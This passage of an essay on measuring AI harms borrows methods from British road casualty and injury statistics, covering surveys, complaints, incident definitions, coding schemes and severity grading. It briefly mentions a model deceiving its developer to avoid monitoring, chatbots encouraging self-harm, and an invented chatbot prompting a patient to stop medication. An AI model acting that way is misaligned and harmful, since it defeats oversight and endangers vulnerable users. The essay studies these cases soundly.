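AI companies hold much more information about possible harm than these laws require them to report. Sidhu and colleagues describe how providers use automated filters to check what users type and what the system answers, slower programs to re-examine flagged conversations, and other programs to search stored logs periodically. Staff then decide which alerts deserve attention. Users also send complaints, although Wei and Heim found that some developers have no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms do not always include a question about what harm occurred.

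Few of these records become "incidents", partly for the innocent reason that they may not show whether anyone was harmed. A safety flag shows only that a conversation looked dangerous or broke the company's rules. The woman with bipolar disorder might have triggered a flag in her third week, but the company would have no way of knowing that she was in hospital a month later. Most people whose conversations trigger the same flag may come to no harm. A complaint can be just as ambiguous. If her sister wrote to cancel the subscription and mentioned the illness in passing, an employee might reasonably file the message under billing.

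The other reason is that companies may have an incentive not to investigate. Under Article 73, the 15 days start when a company becomes aware of a serious incident, so investigating a worrying flag may create a legal duty that the company could otherwise have avoided. The company also has a reason to call what it finds a "policy violation" or a "quality issue". Nobody has shown how often companies avoid investigating or relabel incidents in this way. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that the industry has no standard way of classifying incidents, so two companies with identical records could honestly report very different numbers.

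Automated monitoring also misses incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were operational problems, which a company is well placed to notice. Monitors are likely to miss a larger share of harms that happen in a user's home after the conversation has ended.

Even so, the flags could be useful to a regulator, especially for spotting sudden changes. If a company released a new version of its chatbot and conversations flagged for medical danger rose from 2 to 6 in every 10,000, the regulator would have good reason to investigate, even if nobody yet knew whether any user had been hurt. It would first need to ask whether the company had changed its filters in the same week, because a more sensitive filter could triple the flags on its own.

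## Complaints, professional reports and surveys of the public

Companies hear about only some of the harms their AI systems contribute to, and they decide which of those to call incidents. Other records start with victims who complain, doctors or teachers who notice that something is wrong, employees who go to the authorities, or interviewers who ask people what has happened to them. Britain has relied on interviewers for data on road injuries for almost twenty years.

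### How Britain estimates unreported road injuries

The UK's statistics regulator reviewed the road casualty figures in 2009 and required the Department for Transport to produce a best estimate of the true number of casualties and publish it with the police count. The department describes its survey questions as a response to this requirement, although it began asking them in 2007.

Interviewers for the National Travel Survey visit a random sample of households and ask people whether they have been in a road accident that injured someone, first in the last three years and then in the last 12 months. Anyone who says yes then describes how they were travelling, what injuries they had, whether they got medical help and whether the police knew about the accident.

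The Department for Transport's *Survey data on road accidents*, an article in its annual report for 2012, gives enough figures to roughly reconstruct the published estimate of 640,000 injured adults a year. Of the adults interviewed in 2010–12, 1.6% said they had been injured in the last 12 months and 3.8% in the last three years, which is about 1.27% a year. The average of the two yearly rates is 1.43%. The Department for Transport then assumes that 10% of these people had accidents outside the scope of STATS19, which leaves 1.29%. Applied to roughly 50 million adults, that gives about 645,000 a year.

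With children included, the estimate was 710,000 casualties a year, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 630,000 to 790,000. The police recorded an average of 206,000, or 29% of the estimate. The share varied a lot between road users:

| Adults injured per year, 2008–12 | Survey estimate | 95% interval | Police record | Police as share of survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 450,000 | 390,000–510,000 | 123,000 | 27% |
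| Cyclists | 80,000 | 50,000–100,000 | 14,000 | 18% |
| Pedestrians | 50,000 | 30,000–70,000 | 18,000 | 35% |
| Motorcyclists | 30,000 | 20,000–50,000 | 19,000 | 64% |

Cyclists have the lowest share, as in the hospital comparisons. In the survey, 42% of injured cyclists had crashed without another vehicle, compared with 3% in the police record. The low share for car occupants is more surprising. It may reflect whiplash, which 57% of all injured respondents reported and which often becomes painful only after people have left the scene.

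The figures for 2008–12 imply about 500,000 unreported casualties a year, and the number was much the same for 2011–15. *Roads* (Jones, 2017), a written answer to Parliament, put it at 60,000 serious injuries a year (between 30,000 and 90,000) and 460,000 slight ones (between 380,000 and 540,000). The estimated total, which includes reported casualties, then fell. In its 2021 comparison of sources, the Department for Transport estimated 510,000 non-fatal casualties a year for 2015–19 and 420,000 for 2020. The police recorded about 114,000 non-fatal casualties in 2020, or 27% of the estimate for that year. The department gave no interval for 2020 because the pandemic had made the sample so small. It continues the series in a table listed in its *Road safety statistics*.

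### Where the survey fails

Dead people cannot answer, so the estimate covers only injuries. On the roads this hardly matters, because the police already record almost every death.

Memory is a bigger problem. If people remembered perfectly, the share injured in three years should be nearly three times the share injured in one, or about 4.8%. The survey found 3.8%. People probably forget some older injuries, which makes the three-year figure too low. They also tend to remember events as more recent than they were, which moves injuries from two years ago into the last 12 months and makes the one-year figure too high. The department averages the two, but nobody knows how close the result is to the true figure.

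The choice of recall period has a large effect on the estimate. Aldred's *Inequalities in self-report road injury risk in Britain* analysed the same survey's answers from 147,185 adults in 2007–15. According to the UK Data Service, which supplied the data, 1.7% had been injured in the past year, suggesting about five times as many injuries as the police record. The department's estimate for 2008–12 was only 3.4 times the police figure. Much of the difference is probably because the department used the three-year answers and deducted 10%.

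The respondents' accounts are also hard to reconcile with the police record. They said around 55% of the injury accidents had been reported to the police, yet the police recorded only 29% as many casualties as the survey implied. Officers may have failed to record some reports. Respondents may also have counted a call to an insurer as a report, or described as an injury something a police officer would have ignored. The survey cannot show which explanation matters most.

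Interviewers also never reach some people. The Department for Transport's *NTS 2025* (2026) describes a sample of private households in England, which excludes people living in care homes and prisons. In 2025, 10,893 of the 35,156 households sampled responded fully, and response rates remain well below pre-pandemic levels. Adults answer for children under 11.

In its annual report for 2012, the department warned against using the estimates for single years or for trends, because of the assumptions behind them and their wide margin of error. Unfortunately, the department most needs help with trends. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025) shows that police-recorded casualties per billion vehicle miles fell by 38% between 2014 and 2024. The department is unsure whether this is a real improvement or people have become less likely to report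 minor injuries. The survey estimate of 510,000 is far below the bottom of the 2008–12 interval, so at least some of the decline in the earlier part of that period is probably real.

### Injuries at work

Workplace injury figures help in interpreting such comparisons. British employers must report deaths, certain serious injuries, and injuries that keep someone from their normal work for more than seven days. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, received reports of about 59,000 non-fatal injuries to employees in 2024/25. Based on answers to the Labour Force Survey, a large household survey, an estimated 680,000 workers were injured that year.

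Most of the 680,000 injuries were too minor for the law to require a report, so the 9% that employers reported does not show how well they comply. Among the kinds of injury that employers must report, the regulator estimates that they report about half. That is still poor compliance with a legal duty, but a government that took 9% as the compliance rate could prosecute many employers who had broken no law.

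The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. If a survey found 100,000 people harmed by chatbots and companies had reported 50 serious incidents, the gap would show very little about whether companies were obeying the law. Interviewers would also need to ask how bad each harm was and what kind of system was involved.

### Complaints to public bodies

People who lose money can complain to the police, a consumer agency or an ombudsman, and a statistician could search those complaints for mentions of AI, but most victims never complain. The Office for National Statistics has estimated from its crime survey that fewer than one in seven frauds in England and Wales reach the police or the national fraud reporting service. Victims who are ashamed, or who lost too little to bother, are likely to be missing from the complaints.

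The victim must also have guessed that AI was involved. Suppose criminals use cloned voices in 7,000 frauds a year, 1,000 victims complain, and 200 of them mention AI. The next year, the numbers of frauds and complaints stay the same, but newspapers run many stories about cloned voices and 300 victims mention AI, a rise of 50%. Adding a question about AI to the complaint form would have a similar effect and cause a break in the series.

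Some of those 300 victims will be wrong that the voice was cloned, because a good human mimic on a bad phone line can sound like a clone. A search for "AI" would also return complaints from customers who cannot cancel a chatbot subscription.

Complaints work worst for automated decisions. In *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, lists ways the government's own AI systems could harm people, such as by wrongly stopping their benefits or misjudging their exams. Someone whose benefits stop may well appeal, but they may not be told that software flagged the claim, even though the department knows. Shaffer Shane therefore proposes that the government report incidents from its own use of AI, perhaps by extending the standard under which public bodies already publish descriptions of their algorithms. This is one of the easier ideas to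 carry out, since it requires no cooperation from AI companies and does not depend on what the victim knows, but officials would have to be willing to report their own mistakes.

### Doctors, teachers and social workers

Professionals see many people and keep records, so they might notice harms that victims do not report. Medicine has the longest experience of asking professionals to report harms. In many countries doctors can report suspected side effects of drugs to a regulator. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies of such systems and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Doctors are busy and may be unsure that the drug was to blame.

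Such a system is likely to miss a larger share of AI harms than of drug harms. A medical record normally lists a patient's drugs but not the chatbots the patient talks to, so the doctor would have to ask. Psychiatrists may ask more often than surgeons, in which case reports would overstate the share of harm that is psychological.

Teachers are better placed to identify some harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes, which they shared in group chats. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detection system mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the pupil. In cases like these, staff can find out what the harm was and that AI had a part in it. They would have much more trouble spotting a pupil's growing dependence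 on an AI companion at home.

Social workers may hear about such a pupil from the family, but they are likely to file the case under neglect, self-harm or sexual abuse, since those categories determine what help the child gets. A statistician could find the AI cases only by reading the notes, and only if someone had recorded that AI was involved.

### Staff inside AI companies

Employees can know things that no doctor or victim could, for example that their company stopped investigating a certain kind of safety flag. They also know for certain that an AI system was involved. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous tips in November 2025.

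Tips are very useful to investigators but nearly useless for counting harms. One tip might concern a single user and another a fault that affected a million, and several people might report the same fault. The number of tips also depends heavily on whether employees trust the channel and fear losing their jobs, so it could rise because protection for them had improved. A statistical office would do better to use tips to check other figures. If an employee revealed that a company had relabelled 400 complaints, for example, the office would know that the company's published count was too low.

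### Harm to children

Jiao and colleagues have made the largest collection of AI incidents involving children, with 1,331 cases. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of them, a public repository called AIAAIC supplied 141, and the AI Incident Database supplied 47. Every case reached the researchers through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform. Because nobody asked the children concerned, none of the cases contains a child's own account.

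The researchers sorted the incidents by the main harm to the individual child. The largest group, 475 cases, concerned how AI systems or their users depicted children. It included 316 cases of sexualization and 131 of sexual exploitation. Another 409 cases involved psychological harm, including 79 of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. For 112 incidents, the public reports contained too little information to assign an individual harm.

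Sexualization therefore appears four times as often as compulsive use. Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that it is more common in children's lives, because fake nudes at a school lead to police investigations and headlines, whereas compulsive use builds up in private. No incidents fell into their category for children becoming desensitised, a change that few parents would report to a newspaper.

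The sorting is fairly uncertain. Two people independently coded a sample of 150 incidents, and their agreement on the type of harm scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers conventionally want more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. Better coding would not fix the main problem, which is that children are absent from the data. Jiao and colleagues propose compulsory reporting of child-related incidents, with details such as the child's age band and whether the child had used the system. That would help with harms that an adult knows about, but finding the rest requires asking children.

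### Asking the public about AI harm

Surveys that ask about AI harm in general terms produce numbers that are hard to use. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, surveyed about 3,500 UK residents for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Two-thirds said they had encountered some form of AI-related harm at least a few times, most commonly false information. Scrolling past a fake picture counts as an encounter, so the figure is a better measure of how familiar people are with these problems than of how many have suffered from them.

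A survey meant for counting would need to borrow from the road questions, which ask about a specific event in a specific period. It should also avoid the word "AI" until late in the interview. People who dislike AI may otherwise blame it for too much, and people who think they never use it may stop listening. A short module might look like this:

| Step | Possible wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
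| Screening | "Since 1 December last year, has any of these happened to you?", followed by a list | A list of events jogs the memory and does not require a theory about the cause |
| Items on the list | "Someone who pretended to be a person you know got money from you"; "Someone shared a fake sexual picture of you"; "You became ill or got hurt after following advice from an app or website" | Each item describes a harm without naming the technology |
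| Details | "What happened, and in which month? Did you lose money, see a doctor or miss work?" | Analysts can remove events outside the period or too trivial to count |
| Reporting | "Did you tell the police, the company or anyone else?" | The answers show which harms other records miss |
| AI's part | "Was a chatbot, a computer-made voice or picture, or an automatic decision involved? How do you know?" | Analysts can separate knowledge from guesswork |

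The screening question must not ask whether people use AI, because that would have excluded the girls in Almendralejo, who had never used the app that harmed them.

The last question needs "can't tell" as an answer, and the published results should keep it separate from "no". Suppose 60 people in a survey lost money to an impostor, and 10 said the voice was computer-made, 20 said it was not and 30 could not tell. If the first two groups were right, AI played a part in between 10 and 40 of the cases. The range would be much narrower for chatbots, because people generally know when they have asked one for advice. For refused loans and job applications, nearly everyone would answer "can't tell", so a survey is the wrong tool.

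Children should answer for themselves where possible, on a tablet whose screen their parents cannot see. The National Travel Survey lets adults answer for young children, which makes sense for a broken arm, but a parent may know nothing about a child's conversation with a chatbot. Deaths would need another source, such as coroners, because a survey of living people would miss cases like one that Jiao and colleagues include, in which a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot persona.

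### How many people to interview

Serious AI harms are probably rare in any one year, and rare events require very large surveys. Suppose a harm affects 1 person in 1,000 each year. A survey of 17,000 people, about the size of the National Travel Survey in 2012, would find around 17 of them. The number of interviews needed for a given precision is roughly

n = d × 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (p × r²)

where p is the share of people affected (0.001), r is the acceptable error as a fraction of p, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. The factor d allows for the fact that surveys sample people in clusters, who tend to resemble each other. The Department for Transport uses 1.5 for its road estimates.

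| 95% interval around a true rate of 1 in 1,000 | Interviews needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 per 1,000 | 23,000 |
| 0.75 to 1.25 per 1,000 | 92,000 |
| 0.9 to 1.1 per 1,000 | 576,000 |

Measuring change is even harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 1.25 per 1,000 between two years, a survey would need about 420,000 interviews in each year. Most general surveys would also be too small to produce figures for teenagers alone. If teenagers made up 6% of a sample of 92,000, a rate of 1 per 1,000 would mean only five or six affected teenagers in the sample.

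A government could reduce the cost by adding the module to surveys it already runs and pooling three years of answers, as the department does for roads. About 31,000 interviews a year would then be enough for the middle row of the table. But pooling would make a sudden rise, such as one caused by a new product, show up late and look smaller than it was.

A larger sample does not correct the error from people who answer wrongly. If a harm affected 1 person in 1,000, about 100 of 100,000 respondents would have suffered it. But if just 1 in 1,000 of the others said yes by mistake, because they misread the question or were thinking of something from three years ago, there would also be about 100 false cases, and the estimate would be double the truth. For a harm that affected 1 person in 10, the same error rate would barely change the estimate. So detailed questions about what happened and when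 are worth asking, even though each one makes the interview longer and loses a few more respondents.

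## Deciding what counts as an AI harm and recording AI's part in it

A fraud victim may tell the police that the voice on the phone was computer-generated, but the statistics will include this only if the officer's form has a place for it. Official forms change slowly, so new technologies tend to arrive before the forms can record them. British police have recently had this problem with electric scooters.

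### E-scooters on an old form

In STATS19, an officer picks each vehicle's type from a list. E-scooters were not on the list when police began recording them in 2020, so officers chose "other vehicle" and described the scooter in a free-text box. The Department for Transport uses this box, which dates from 2011, mainly to reclassify misfiled vehicles and to see which new kinds of vehicle need their own category.

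The box produced usable figures. According to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain* (2025), police recorded 1,390 casualties in collisions involving e-scooters in 2024, including 1,096 e-scooter riders. But staff have to check the descriptions, because an officer who writes only "scooter" might mean a small motorcycle, a mobility scooter or a scooter with no motor.

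The figures are much weaker on how many people get hurt on rental e-scooters, which the government presumably wants to know because it is running trials of them in about 20 areas. Outside London, 363 riders were casualties in trial areas in 2024. Police recorded 79 of them as riding rental scooters and 61 as riding private ones, and did not record the type for the other 223. The number on rental scooters could therefore be anywhere from 79 to 302. It would be about 205 if the unrecorded cases split the same way as the recorded ones, but nobody can check that. Police could probably have found out the type in many of the cases where it is missing, since Merseyside's force left it unknown for only 2 of 48 scooters, while London's Metropolitan Police left it unknown for 244 of 263.

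Electric bicycles are even harder to find. South Yorkshire Police explain that the form counts them as pedal cycles, with no way to separate the two. A voice-cloning scam that an officer files as ordinary fraud is hidden in the same way, unless the officer mentions AI in a free-text box.

Adding a proper category for e-scooters has taken years. The trade publication Zag Daily reported that a new type called "powered personal transporter" would apply from the 2024 data. But the Department for Transport still had to rely on free text for its 2024 figures, and its *STATS19 collection and use* (2025) reports that some police forces were still using the 2011 version of the form that November. The department reviews the form only about every five to ten years, according to its *Road safety factors* (2024), and the latest review took place in 2018, before police had recorded any e-scooters.

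The slow changeover also makes the trend harder to interpret. UKROEd, a British road safety organisation, reports a provisional 1,484 e-scooter casualties for 2025, 7% more than in 2024. More people may have been hurt, or officers who had just received the new form may have found e-scooters easier to record.

AI products change within months, so a fixed list of them on a form would soon be out of date. It would be better to ask for the product's name in free text and have staff sort the answers into categories every few months.

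### What happened when police got a shorter list of causes

The revised form also changed how police record the causes of a collision. From 2005, an officer who attended the scene could choose up to six of 77 "contributory factors", such as a slippery road or a driver who had been drinking, and mark each one as "very likely" or "possible". The new list has 37 "road safety factors".

Police forces switched at different times, which made it possible to compare the two lists within one year. In 2024, officers used the old list for 69% of the collisions with any recorded factor and the new list for 31%. The Department for Transport's *Guide to road safety and contributory factors for reported road casualties* converts the old answers into the new categories and sets the results side by side:

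| Factor | Share of collisions, old list | Share of collisions, new list |
|---|---|---|
| Driver overshot a junction or made a poor turn or manoeuvre | 12% | 24% |
| Driver was aggressive, dangerous or reckless | 26% | 15% |
| Driver exceeded the speed limit | 7% | 14% |
| Something distracted the driver | 5% | 11% |
| Driver passed too close to someone | 1% | 10% |

Taken at face value, these figures would mean that speeding had doubled and reckless driving had fallen by two-fifths. The forces that switched early may differ from the rest, but that is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Forces that kept the old list recorded much the same pattern in 2024 as in 2022. Later research for the department looked at ten forces that had switched and found that speed-related factors, which include reckless driving, made up a smaller share in all ten.

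That research, summarised in the Department for Transport's *STATS19 collection and use* (May 2026), also included interviews in five police areas. Some participants had received little training on the change. One said that busy officers use "the quickest method", and another said that options further down the list are easy to miss. Five areas are too few to show which explanation matters most. The department has withdrawn some tables that compared local areas, and its *Guide to contributory factors (and road safety factors)* (2026) still advises caution in comparing the two kinds of data.

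An agency that records AI harms will have to revise its categories more often than the police do. Each time, it could assign some staff at random to the new form and keep the rest on the old one for a few months. It could then compare the two groups to measure how much the new form had changed the figures, and adjust the earlier figures to match. The British police ran something like this experiment by accident, but without random assignment, so the results are harder to interpret.

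The recorded causes of a collision can also change as investigators learn more. For the Department for Transport's *Contributory factors in fatal collisions* (2023), 38 police forces reviewed 1,053 fatal collisions from 2021, at least 18 months after they happened. They dropped 36% of the factors officers had first recorded, and 41% of the factors on the final list were new. The share of collisions with speeding or driving too fast for the conditions recorded as a factor rose from 26% to 35%. Drug impairment rose from 5.8% to 10.1%, probably because test results take time to arrive. "Failed to look properly", which an officer can easily assume at the roadside, fell from 26.6% to 21.7%.

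But the ranking of causes hardly changed, with a correlation of more than 0.9 between the first and final lists. Early judgements were therefore good enough to show which causes were common, but unreliable for any particular crash. I expect the same of AI harms, except that the later evidence may never become available.

A company may delete its chat logs or replace the version of the model that gave the harmful answer. Coders should therefore date each judgement they record about the cause of an AI harm, and should be able to change that judgement later.

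### What four definitions include

An official also has to decide whether an event belongs in the statistics. The OECD's definition of an "AI incident", the broadest of the government definitions, covers any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) includes mental health under harm to health, and financial losses under harm to property. It counts deliberate misuse, and can also count harm from building a system, such as training it on copyrighted work without permission. It puts near misses in a separate category, "hazards".

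The table sets this beside the definitions in the two laws and the AI Incident Database, using the wording that Sidhu and colleagues collected.

| Definition | Does harm have to happen? | Link between AI and the harm | Harms that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident" | Yes | Direct or indirect | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human, labour or intellectual property rights |
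| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Yes | Direct or indirect | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Yes, except for some cases in which a model deceives its developer | Stolen or altered model weights, loss of control, or a catastrophic risk | Death or injury; any harm from a catastrophic risk |
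| AI Incident Database | No, near harm is enough | An AI system is "implicated" | Alleged harm to people, property or the environment |

Suppose a pensioner gets a call from a cloned voice, recognises the trick and hangs up. The OECD would class this as a hazard, and the AI Incident Database could list it as a near harm, but it falls outside both the AI Act and California's law. If she loses £300 instead, the OECD would class it as an incident, though it probably wouldn't be a "serious" one under the AI Act. A model that deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, without hurting anyone, could be an incident under California's law but only a hazard for the OECD. A rise in one of these counts may therefore not show up in the others.

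The OECD's definition is the best starting point for a national statistic, because it covers most kinds of harm and separates actual harm from near misses. Its main weakness is that "indirectly" has no obvious limit. Suppose a navigation app sends a driver along a quiet road, where a tree falls on her car. The definition covers this case because the use of AI led indirectly to her injury. The AI Incident Database's test is whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI system. This does not exclude the case either, since she would otherwise have been on another road. A statistical office could add a condition that the AI system must have made that kind of harm more likely. That condition would exclude the case unless the app tended to choose roads where trees were more likely to fall.

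### Counting faults, events and people

On the roads, counting events gives a similar total to counting people. The 1,390 e-scooter casualties in 2024 came from 1,312 collisions, or 1.06 per collision. One faulty AI system can harm thousands of people, so the number of people harmed by AI can be far larger than the number of events.

Mengesha and colleagues came across this problem when they used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or had failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12, which the model estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the 12 were about individual people, and three described safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give dangerous answers. The other three each combined many cases in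 one story, and almost the whole estimate must come from them. One of these three drew on a statement from OpenAI about its users.

The number of entries therefore rose sixfold, while the estimated number of harms rose at least five-thousandfold. Neither is a good measure of how much worse the problem became, because counting entries gives a safety test the same weight as a death, and the estimate depends heavily on whether a company published a figure that year.

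Perset and Aranda included the phrase "series of events" in the OECD's definition partly so that many small incidents could add up to a serious one. If software wrongly stops the benefits of 4,000 people, an official using this definition could reasonably record either one serious incident or 4,000 smaller ones.

The OECD's monitor has the opposite problem, because its four-day limit on grouping articles can turn one harm into several entries. If a man dies in March, his family sues in June and the trial opens the following year, news of each event may produce a new entry. To prevent this, the OECD has a language model compare each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones and merge those that match. But the model may miss a match if coverage of the trial differs too much from coverage of the death.

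News coverage can affect whether the monitor records a harm as having happened. When articles about the same event fall into different categories, the monitor uses the most common one. If one article reports an injury and two others discuss only what might go wrong, the monitor records the event as a hazard. In November 2024, the OECD replaced older machine-learning techniques with language models, and it has been relabelling earlier entries to match. It may have to relabel entries again whenever it replaces the models, since a new model could sort the same articles differently, just as police officers did with a new list.

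STATS19 offers a good solution by linking records of the collision, each vehicle and each casualty. An AI statistic could similarly link records of the fault, each harmful event and each person harmed. If the benefits software stopped two payments for each of its 4,000 victims, the office would report one fault, 8,000 harmful events and 4,000 people harmed. Engineers and regulators would want the number of faults, because each needs fixing. The number of people should be the headline figure, since it shows how far the harm spread and a company cannot reduce it by combining many complaints into one incident. Estimates like the one based on OpenAI's statement belong in a separate column, because they are not based on individual records.

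### What existing schemes record about AI's part

Most existing schemes for coding AI incidents concentrate on either the harm or the cause. The AI Harm Framework, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, such as an observable injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has happened from harm that may still happen. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy deals with why a system failed. A coder records what the system was for (such as recognising faces), what technique it used and what went wrong technically (such as biased training data), and marks each answer as "known" or "potential".

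The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has a causal taxonomy, which classifies cases by who or what caused the problem, whether it was intentional and when it arose, and a domain taxonomy, which sorts them into seven areas and 24 subdivisions. Both were designed for future risks, but MIT's AI Incident Tracker also uses them to classify incidents that have already happened.

Using several schemes together is reasonable, because they help answer different questions. But Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody has applied any of them to the whole AI Incident Database, so researchers cannot yet break down all its entries by cause. They also point out that categories based on technology go out of date. A scheme from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other", as the police do with e-scooters in road casualty records.

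The OECD's common reporting framework is the most relevant scheme for official statistics, because governments are its intended users. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, chose 29 questions from 88 in four existing schemes. Only seven are compulsory: the title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, and the system's name and version are optional. Optional fields suit a form that anyone can fill in, since a victim may not know which system was involved, but a statistical office needs both the date and the country to include a report in a yearly national total.

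The question about AI's part offers six answers, plus "other", and the person reporting can choose more than one:

| Answer | Example from the framework |
|---|---|
| Direct cause | A self-driving car misreads road signals and crashes |
| Contributing factor | A traffic management system adds to congestion during an emergency |
| Failure to act | A fraud detection system misses suspicious payments |
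| Overreliance and intentional misuse | A doctor accepts a wrong treatment that an AI tool suggested |
| Human error | A data scientist trains a model on flawed data |
| Failure to comply with legal frameworks | A system breaks data protection law |

The fourth answer covers both the doctor who trusted the tool too much and someone who deliberately uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent, although a regulator would deal with these cases very differently. The categories also overlap. The doctor's case could also be a "direct cause", because the tool gave a wrong answer, or a "contributing factor", because the doctor made the final decision. Allowing several answers avoids a forced choice, but two careful people could still choose different answers for the same case.

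More seriously for statistics, the question has no "unknown" option, and the form has no field for the strength of the evidence. A person who only suspects that AI was involved has to choose one of the six answers or explain the doubt under "other". The police form handles this better by offering "very likely" and "possible" as options.

Coders may classify the same incident differently. The two people who sorted a sample of incidents involving children, described earlier, scored 0.73 for agreement on the type of harm. Agreement on the part AI played could well be lower, since news stories usually establish that somebody was hurt but may contain little about what the software did. Before adopting a scheme, a statistical office should have two people independently code the same few hundred cases, then merge or drop the categories they often disagree on.

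A box marked "AI involved" would be easier to agree on, but it could produce misleading totals. Suppose a child protection hotline adds this box to its reporting form. One company ticks it when a user creates a fake sexual image with an AI tool. Another ticks it when it scans data collected for training a model and finds old photographs of real abuse. Both companies have a reasonable case, and both reports matter. But if the second company scans a huge archive, the hotline's AI total could multiply within a month even though people are making no more fake images than before. To keep these cases separate, companies need to record on the form what the AI system did.

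### A short scheme, and one case

The scheme below has six questions. The last two columns apply it to the invented case of the woman with bipolar disorder who stopped her medication after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot. The first shows the hospital's record on the day she arrives, and the second shows it four months later, after a doctor has asked about the chatbot and she has shared the conversations.

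| Question | Possible answers | On arrival | Four months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was an AI system involved? | Yes; no; asked but could not tell; nobody asked | Nobody asked | Yes |
| What did it do? | Gave false or harmful content; took a harmful action; failed to act; helped one person harm another; nothing relevant; unknown | Unknown | Gave harmful content |
| Did that contribute to the harm? | Very likely; possibly; no; unknown | Unknown | Possibly |
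| What is the best evidence? | Technical record; expert examination; someone's account; none yet | None yet | Technical record |
| Which system and version? | Name and version; name only; unknown | Unknown | Name only |
| Do other cases share the same fault? | Reference number of the fault; none found; nobody checked | Nobody checked | Nobody checked |

The conversations are strong evidence of what the chatbot told her but weaker evidence that it changed what she did, because people with bipolar disorder also stop taking medication without encouragement. A careful coder would therefore choose "possibly", even though the example assumes that the chatbot did contribute. If a doctor later noted that she had never missed a dose before and had quoted the chatbot when she stopped, the coder could change the answer to "very likely".

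For the question about evidence, coders record what kind exists, because they are more likely to agree that there is a transcript than on whether the evidence is "strong". The version is still missing after four months because the app shows users only the product's name. The company could supply it and check whether other users received similar answers. Without the company's help, a regulator would not know whether this was one bad conversation or part of a fault affecting thousands of people.

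"Nobody asked" is a separate answer because readers can easily mistake a blank for a "no". West Midlands Police handled a similar problem well when someone requested the number of e-bikes they had seized each year. Their system had no e-bike category before 2023, so their table shows dashes for 2021 and 2022, and 30 for 2023. If they had entered zeros, readers might have thought that e-bike seizures began in 2023.

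For AI harms, the blanks could easily outnumber the answers. Suppose that out of 1,000 hospital admissions for self-harm, 20 are recorded as involving AI, 180 as not involving it, and 50 as unknown because the patient could not tell, while nobody asked about the other 750. The known cases make up 2% of admissions, but AI could have been involved in up to 82%. Among the 200 patients with a clear answer, the share is 10%, which is probably too high because doctors are more likely to ask when they already suspect a chatbot. A hospital could get a much better estimate by choosing 200 patients at random and asking all of them.

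## Grading how serious a harm was

A count of AI harms that gives a £50 fraud the same weight as a death is of limited use, so a statistical office also has to record how serious each harm was. British police grade every non-fatal road injury as serious or slight, and since 2012 they have been changing their grading method. The change increased the number of injuries recorded as serious, although the injuries themselves were no worse, and government statisticians are still correcting for it.

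### The officer's judgement and the injury list

Under the older method, the officer chose the grade. An injury was serious if it put someone in hospital as an in-patient, or if it was one of a set that included fractures, concussion and severe cuts, whether or not the person was admitted. Sprains, whiplash and bruises counted as slight. At the roadside, an officer often can't tell a broken ankle from a sprained one, and can't know whether a hospital will admit someone.

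The Department for Transport's *Linking Police and Hospital data on Road Accidents in England* (2012) matched about 190,000 police records from 1999–2009 to records of hospital admissions. All of these casualties met the definition of "serious" because a hospital had admitted them, but police had graded only 58% of them that way. Officers did much better with severe injuries, grading 74% of fractures as serious but fewer than a quarter of sprains and superficial injuries to the neck. Some patients probably had minor injuries and met the definition only because a hospital kept them in for observation, so the 58% figure probably understates how well officers judged injuries.

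With injury-based reporting, the newer method, the officer picks the casualty's injuries from a list and the computer grades the casualty by the worst one. The Department for Transport's *Guide to severity adjustments for reported road casualties Great Britain* (2024) gives the full list. The table shows six injury types from the list and, for each, the number of casualties in 2024 for whom it was the worst injury. The numbers cover the police forces that used such a list, except London's Metropolitan Police.

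| Worst injury | Detailed grade | Grade in the main statistics | Casualties, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken neck or back | Very serious | Serious | 807 |
| Fractured pelvis or upper leg | Moderately serious | Serious | 1,236 |
| Fractured arm, collarbone or hand | Less serious | Serious | 3,089 |
| Other head injury | Less serious | Serious | 3,359 |
| Whiplash or neck pain | Slight | Slight | 19,366 |
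| Bruising | Slight | Slight | 11,762 |

The detailed grades are useful because the KSI figure counts a broken finger the same as a broken neck. According to the Department for Transport, 61% of seriously injured people in these forces' areas (this time including London) had injuries graded "less serious".

An officer using the list still has to judge whether the ankle is broken. Officers can also avoid choosing from the list by recording an injury as "other". The Metropolitan Police did this for about a quarter of injuries in 2024, so the table leaves London out.

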